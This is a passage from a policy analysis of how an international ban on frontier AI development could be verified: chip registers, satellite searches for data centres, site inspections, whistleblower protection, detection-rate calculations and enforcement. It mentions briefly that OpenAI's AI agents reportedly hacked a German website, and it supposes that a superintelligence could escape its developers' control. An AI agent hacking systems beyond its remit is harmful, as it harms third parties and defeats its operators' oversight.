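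Commercial secrecy makes inspection harder in both fields, and AI companies might resist inspectors as Pfizer did in 1994. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and could still publish its main conclusions, but a foreign inspector at a rival's data centre would probably get less.

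AI may also reduce the number of insiders who could reveal a secret project, as it might in a weapons program. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A hidden laboratory that used agents in place of most of its researchers would still need people to build the site, supply the power and install the chips. The agents would also need their own chips, so a project with fewer people might need a larger cluster, which would be easier to find.

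## Designing checks for a tool-only AI regime

Under a tool-only regime, inspectors would check that the chips at declared data centres were doing only permitted work, and would search everywhere else for undeclared clusters. Iraq's nuclear program shows the danger of neglecting the search. The fuel accounts at Tuwaitha balanced while scientists in nearby buildings worked on enrichment. People who draft AI agreements have thought harder about checking declared sites. In eight sets of proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten list 15 kinds of measure for controlling declared chips and only eight for finding hidden ones.

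*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main checks into six layers. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that each layer could eventually give useful evidence without the others. But they say the hardware needs much more research before it could withstand a determined government, and that it is unclear how well any of the three human layers would work. A regime that began soon would have to rely mostly on methods that weapons inspectors already know.

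### Counting the chips

UNSCOM exposed Iraq's cover story by comparing what the country had bought with what inspectors could find. A chip register would allow the same comparison. Manufacturers would report every advanced chip they made, owners would declare what they already held, and inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to show whether any were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. If the register captured all new production, inspectors would have to find hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the handful of factories that make the chips.

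The present records are a poor start. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips but has matched only about 15 per cent of them to particular buildings. It looked only for the largest sites, so a fuller search would locate more. Of the 4.5 million chips it has not traced to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for even after more tracing.

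A cluster of 10,000 chips would be only 0.05 per cent of a total of 20 million, far below the 5 per cent error that would be respectable in most inventories. Even a register that was 99.9 per cent complete would miss about 20,000 chips, enough for two such clusters. The register can limit how large a hidden cluster could be, but a gap in it would rarely prove a violation, because the
 chips might have been broken, resold or badly recorded. The gap in Iraq was proportionally far larger, with more than two-fifths of the growth media missing, and hospitals could not have used it.

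Sales records can also misstate where goods end up, as Iraq's false end-user certificates did. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to the company. Even an accurate count at delivery doesn't show where chips are a year later, so inspectors would have to repeat it.

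Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons suggests two more rules. Inspectors should watch owners scrap chips, because nobody can verify a disposal afterwards. The regime should also give owners a grace period to correct their first declarations without penalty. Otherwise an owner who had left something out might quietly get rid of it, and the unexplained gap would look like a hidden cluster for years.

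### Searching for undeclared sites

Data centres are easier to recognise from above than weapons plants were, because they give off so much heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing its 10 megawatts of heat usually takes a row of tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which looks odd beside so small a building. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

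The claim that satellite images can reveal data centres as small as 10 megawatts comes from a small test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built software to detect data centres in satellite images and tried it on sites whose power capacity was known. It detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

The test provides no data on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the method might stop working anywhere in that range. Four misses are too few to show that the software cannot find small sites. If it could find half of them, it would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The result for large sites may be too optimistic, because these were ordinary data centres that nobody was hiding.

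Data centres with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually use a type of cooling machine found on 3 per cent of American commercial buildings. The cooling towers are equally common, so rarity alone would not single out a data centre of either size. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so 3 per cent is more than 150,000 candidates, and inspectors would need some other reason to visit one.

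Electricity records could narrow the search, but only where power companies cooperate. A 2023 study estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check one by one. It also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the capacity a 100-chip cluster needs. Aircraft would capture more detail than satellites, but a suspect government can close its airspace.

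Satellites will also become less useful as training gets more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that computing needs fall each year at a rate that would cut a task from 100,000 chips today to 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Physical search would be a temporary measure unless a ban on research or something similar slowed this trend.

### Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors can start with access rights, because visiting a building needs no new technology. The Additional Protocol is a good model for notice, since it lets inspectors who are already on a site visit buildings there with as little as two hours' notice. The agreement must also set the site's boundaries, as the 1993 dispute at Berdsk shows, where Russia defined the site by its legal owner. Inspectors should be able to enter every building that shares a power supply or data cables with the declared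 one, whoever owns it.

Inspection rights also have to be easy to use. Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a challenge inspection, yet none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demands one publicly accuses another and may turn out to be wrong. Random visits and resident inspectors imply no accusation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants.

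Once inside, inspectors would have to establish what the chips had been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a material balance for computing. The owner records every job, inspectors check a sample of the records, and the two sides add up the hours to see whether enough remain unexplained for a banned run. A centre with 10,000 H100s has about 88 million chip-hours a year. If each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.8 per cent of the year's total. Inspectors could rule out such a run only if the accounts were accurate to better than one per cent. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 79 per cent, so inspectors could detect it even from careless accounts.

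Checking the records is harder than adding them up. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs and compare the results, but they would need a computing centre that both countries trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a link to the outside that is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for a large training run. A secure processor attached to each chip could also record what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

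Some American politicians want evaluators inside the companies as well. On 19 November 2026 three members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Outsiders usually know nothing about models at that stage. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's abilities grow and on the resources used to develop it.

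A rival bill from Senator Adam Schiff would leave the testing to independent organisations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies. Private firms may be able to hire people with the right skills more easily than a government agency can, but an auditor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that pays it.

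None of this is law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary safety accord that leading AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September, after Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. A White House task force has since told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would also cover only companies within reach of American law, so it could form the American half of an international regime.

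Inspectors can have access to a site and still misjudge it. UNSCOM inspectors were inside Al Hakam in 1994 when one team wrongly reported that the plant could not make biological weapons. AI inspectors could make the same mistake if they knew less about training models than the engineers they were questioning, and the people who know most usually work for AI companies.

### Protecting insiders

Pasechnik, Chang and the Iraqi nuclear engineer all had to leave their countries to be of use. A regime that wants such people to come forward needs a reporting channel outside their government's control and a promise of asylum for them and their families. The UN Security Council tried something similar in Iraq with Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which let inspectors interview Iraqis abroad and take their relatives out with them. The inspectors had not used this power when the war began four months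 later. Even with these protections, a scientist who left might still fear for cousins and colleagues who stayed behind.

AI companies have recently given their staff mixed signals about speaking up. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials kept quiet for weeks about its AI agents having hacked a German website. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom said he believed it was for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. His account is one side of an employment dispute, but colleagues who believed it would hesitate to report anything.

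DLA Piper's *US Federal* describes a June 2026 draft bill that combined whistleblower protections with compulsory outside audits. Advocacy groups seem to rank the audits higher. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but it listed binding standards and independent audits as the minimum and whistleblower protections among the other measures that deserved attention. For hidden projects, the historical cases suggest ranking whistleblower protections above audits, because insiders exposed three of the six programs and routine inspections exposed none.

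Officials also have to listen to insiders who come forward, and American officials were slow to do so with the Soviet scientist Sergei Popov. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, sees a similar risk with AI. He doubts that untrained officers would recognise valuable technical information, and recommends basic instruction for all officers. He also writes that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work on AI, and that fear of the technology may move them more than national rivalry does. If so, an international safety body might attract people who would never agree to spy for a foreign country.

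Interviews let inspectors question people who don't come forward and, as in Iraq, check their answers against other records. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. An inspectorate could keep in touch with a group of that size and ask why a dozen specialists had all left for jobs they would not describe. This would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, so the regime would need strict limits on what it recorded and who could see it.

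Jobs matter too, because a ban would put some of these people out of work. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid them to do civilian research. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it. The survey measured what people said, not what they did. AI researchers also have many more well-paid alternatives than Russian physicists had in the 1990s.

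### A time budget

The checks also have to work quickly. At the historical exposure rate, a banned training run of 290 days, or 0.79 years, has about a 6 per cent chance of being exposed before it ends. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the exposure rate λ has to satisfy exp(−0.79λ) = 0.1, which gives λ = 2.9 a year. That is 36 times the historical rate, and at that rate a project would be exposed after about four months on average. The table gives the same calculation for training runs of other lengths.

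| Project | Chance of exposure in time at 0.08 a year | Yearly rate needed for a 50% chance | Yearly rate needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days of training | 0.6% | 8.7 | 29 |
| 290 days of training | 6% | 0.87 | 2.9 |
| One year of construction, then 290 days of training | 13% | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| Three years of construction, then 290 days of training | 26% | 0.18 | 0.61 |

Inspectors should look for clusters during construction, which gives them much more time to find a violation. The time available must also cover the response. If governments need 60 days to confirm a violation and stop it, they must discover a 290-day run within 230 days, and the rate needed for a 90 per cent chance of doing so rises to 3.7 a year.

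Inspections of declared sites could plausibly reach a detection rate of 2.9 a year if inspectors visited monthly and each visit had a 21 per cent chance of noticing the banned work. Even perfect annual visits could not reach that rate, because about a fifth of 290-day runs would fall entirely between two visits. Resident inspectors with reliable measurements could do much better than monthly or annual visits.

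No single check has to be very good at detecting undeclared clusters of 10,000 chips or more. If satellites, chip accounts, power records and insiders each had a 44 per cent chance of exposing a project in time, and worked independently, the combined chance would be 90 per cent. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that could silence its staff could probably also keep inspectors away from its power companies. Still, 90 per cent looks achievable with enough effort, particularly if construction takes a year or more.

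Undeclared clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer are the main difficulty. Satellites and chip accounts would do little to reveal them, which leaves insiders and intelligence agencies. Exposing a project with 100 people who knew its purpose would require each of them to have a 2.9 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If the share of Biopreparat's 30,000 employees who officially knew its purpose was the same as at the virus institute Vector, about 200 people knew. Over 15 hidden years, that makes some 3,000 person-years for one decisive defection, so reporting would have to be roughly 90 times as common as it was there. The comparison is crude, and researchers in open countries speak out far more readily than Soviet ones could, but no whistleblower protection scheme has been shown to increase reporting that much.

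The best defence against small clusters is that they are slow. A thousand H100s would need about eight years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, and even at the historical rate of detection, a project would have a 47 per cent chance of being exposed in that time. The danger grows if better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model with 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same cluster could complete in 290 days.

### After a violation

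Past responses to suspected weapons programs were too slow to work for AI training runs. A 290-day run would have finished, or nearly finished, between UNSCOM's review of the evidence and Iraq's first admission, or between Pasechnik's defection and the first visit to a Biopreparat institute. An AI agreement would have to set its response deadlines in advance.

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, explains that speed matters because a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model. He recommends monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in steps, perhaps starting with stricter inspection or the loss of access to the other side's markets. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and let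 the coalition disrupt a project by other means if those failed.

A useful intermediate step is to switch off the suspect chips while inspectors investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one place. A shutdown costs money, but an innocent owner can resume work afterwards, which was not possible at Sudan's medicine factory after US missiles destroyed it in 1998.

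The agreement should also specify how to treat a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest making it a violation in its own right. Other countries could then penalise a government for barring inspectors, even if they could not prove what it was hiding.

It is much less clear who would decide. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement, so that no single government can use inspections as a weapon. The MIRI draft gives authority to a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. If one of them were the suspect, the other could expect no help from the council and would have to act alone. The Security Council veto gives the BWC the same weakness.

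Some critics object that a country could throw the inspectors out and start training. According to the estimate in the last section, 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI limit in three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the warning to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely instead on strong verification and the will to enforce it. Penalties worked on Taiwan because it depended on the United States. Neither China nor the United States depends on the other to that extent, so the threat of penalties would be weakest against the countries with the most chips.

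### Guarding against false accusations

More checks will produce more false alarms. Mulligan describes an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even at its laboratory accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 20 of every 1,000 honest researchers, probably more than the number of real violators in a group that size. A flag could therefore justify a second conversation, but not a sanction.

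AI also makes it easier to invent evidence. Mulligan warns that a dishonest informant can now use a language model to produce a consistent story with supporting photographs and documents. Curveball misled American intelligence for years with little more than his own account. An inspectorate should therefore find out how an informant could know what he claims, and keep the original files so other experts can examine them.

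The standard of proof should rise with the severity of the response. One credible report would be enough for an inspection, which does limited harm if it finds nothing. A shutdown would need physical evidence or records from someone other than the accuser. Before imposing sanctions or using force, governments should require at least two kinds of evidence from separate sources and let the accused country respond to the evidence. The Al-Shifa strike, which relied largely on one soil sample, would not have met this standard.

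Accused governments also need a way to clear themselves, which Iraq lacked in 2002 and 2003. An AI inspectorate could provide one by stating before a visit which findings would close the case.

### Monitoring that is also spying

Daley mainly argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He begins with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were meant to help where instruments could not tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also see other things worth knowing. The two sides failed to agree on a full ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

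The records that show whether an AI training run is legal may also reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power or which sites do military work, so governments will withhold some of these records. The other side will then be less sure of compliance and ask for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Opponents can use each remaining doubt to argue that the agreement is unverifiable. AI makes the problem worse because it can draw unexpected conclusions from harmless-looking data, including old stored data.

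Daley proposes what he calls filterability, meaning that a monitoring system should answer the agreed question and reveal as little else as possible, and that the inspected country should be able to verify this. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce the extra information revealed in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods work against a hostile state. Daley also wants the two sides to test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades on joint testing for the nuclear test ban, and he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds.

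The argument explains much of the record, including the American drug industry's alarm after Pfizer's experience in 1994. But Evans Medical received Russian visitors in the same period and answered their suspicions with help from government advisers. Prepared companies can apparently show a lot without giving away everything. Daley is also discussing a modest agreement, under which both countries keep developing AI and only warn each other of large runs. He says that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to join. A tool-only ban is more demanding, but it might also change that calculation. A government that believed superintelligence would escape its own control would gain nothing from building it first, and might accept some spying to stop everyone else. Monitoring cannot settle the political question of whether governments will come to believe this.

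### Cheating and deterrence

Another common objection is that some country will cheat, so a ban would only hold back the countries that obey it. The history of weapons treaties partly supports this objection, since the Soviet Union built its largest germ weapons program after signing the BWC. The objection is also stronger for AI than for germ weapons. A hidden stock of anthrax is dangerous but would not let its owner dominate the world, whereas supporters of a ban believe that a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

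However, secrecy would slow a government that cheated, because it would have fewer chips and fewer people to choose from. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need eight years for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run that 100,000 H100s could finish in 290 days. Without a ban, every developer could use the larger cluster. An imperfectly enforced ban could therefore still delay development by years, unless research meanwhile made small clusters sufficient. That delay would not be enough if the world needs decades, as Scher and colleagues suggest it may.

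Supporters of inspection reply that even a modest chance of being caught will deter most governments. A simple model shows when this is true. Let p be the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating successfully and C the cost of being caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

pC > (1 − p)G.

If the chance of detection is 6 per cent, the penalty must be almost 16 times as large as the gain from success to deter a violation. At 50 per cent, it only has to exceed the gain, and at 90 per cent, a ninth of the gain is enough. A small chance of detection may therefore deter a company that wants a slightly better product, but it is unlikely to deter a government that expects a decisive military advantage, because no penalty would be 16 times as large as that advantage.

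Iraq's behaviour fits the model, since it abandoned its biological weapons program only when the inspectors had become much harder to fool and discovery would have ended its chance of relief from sanctions.
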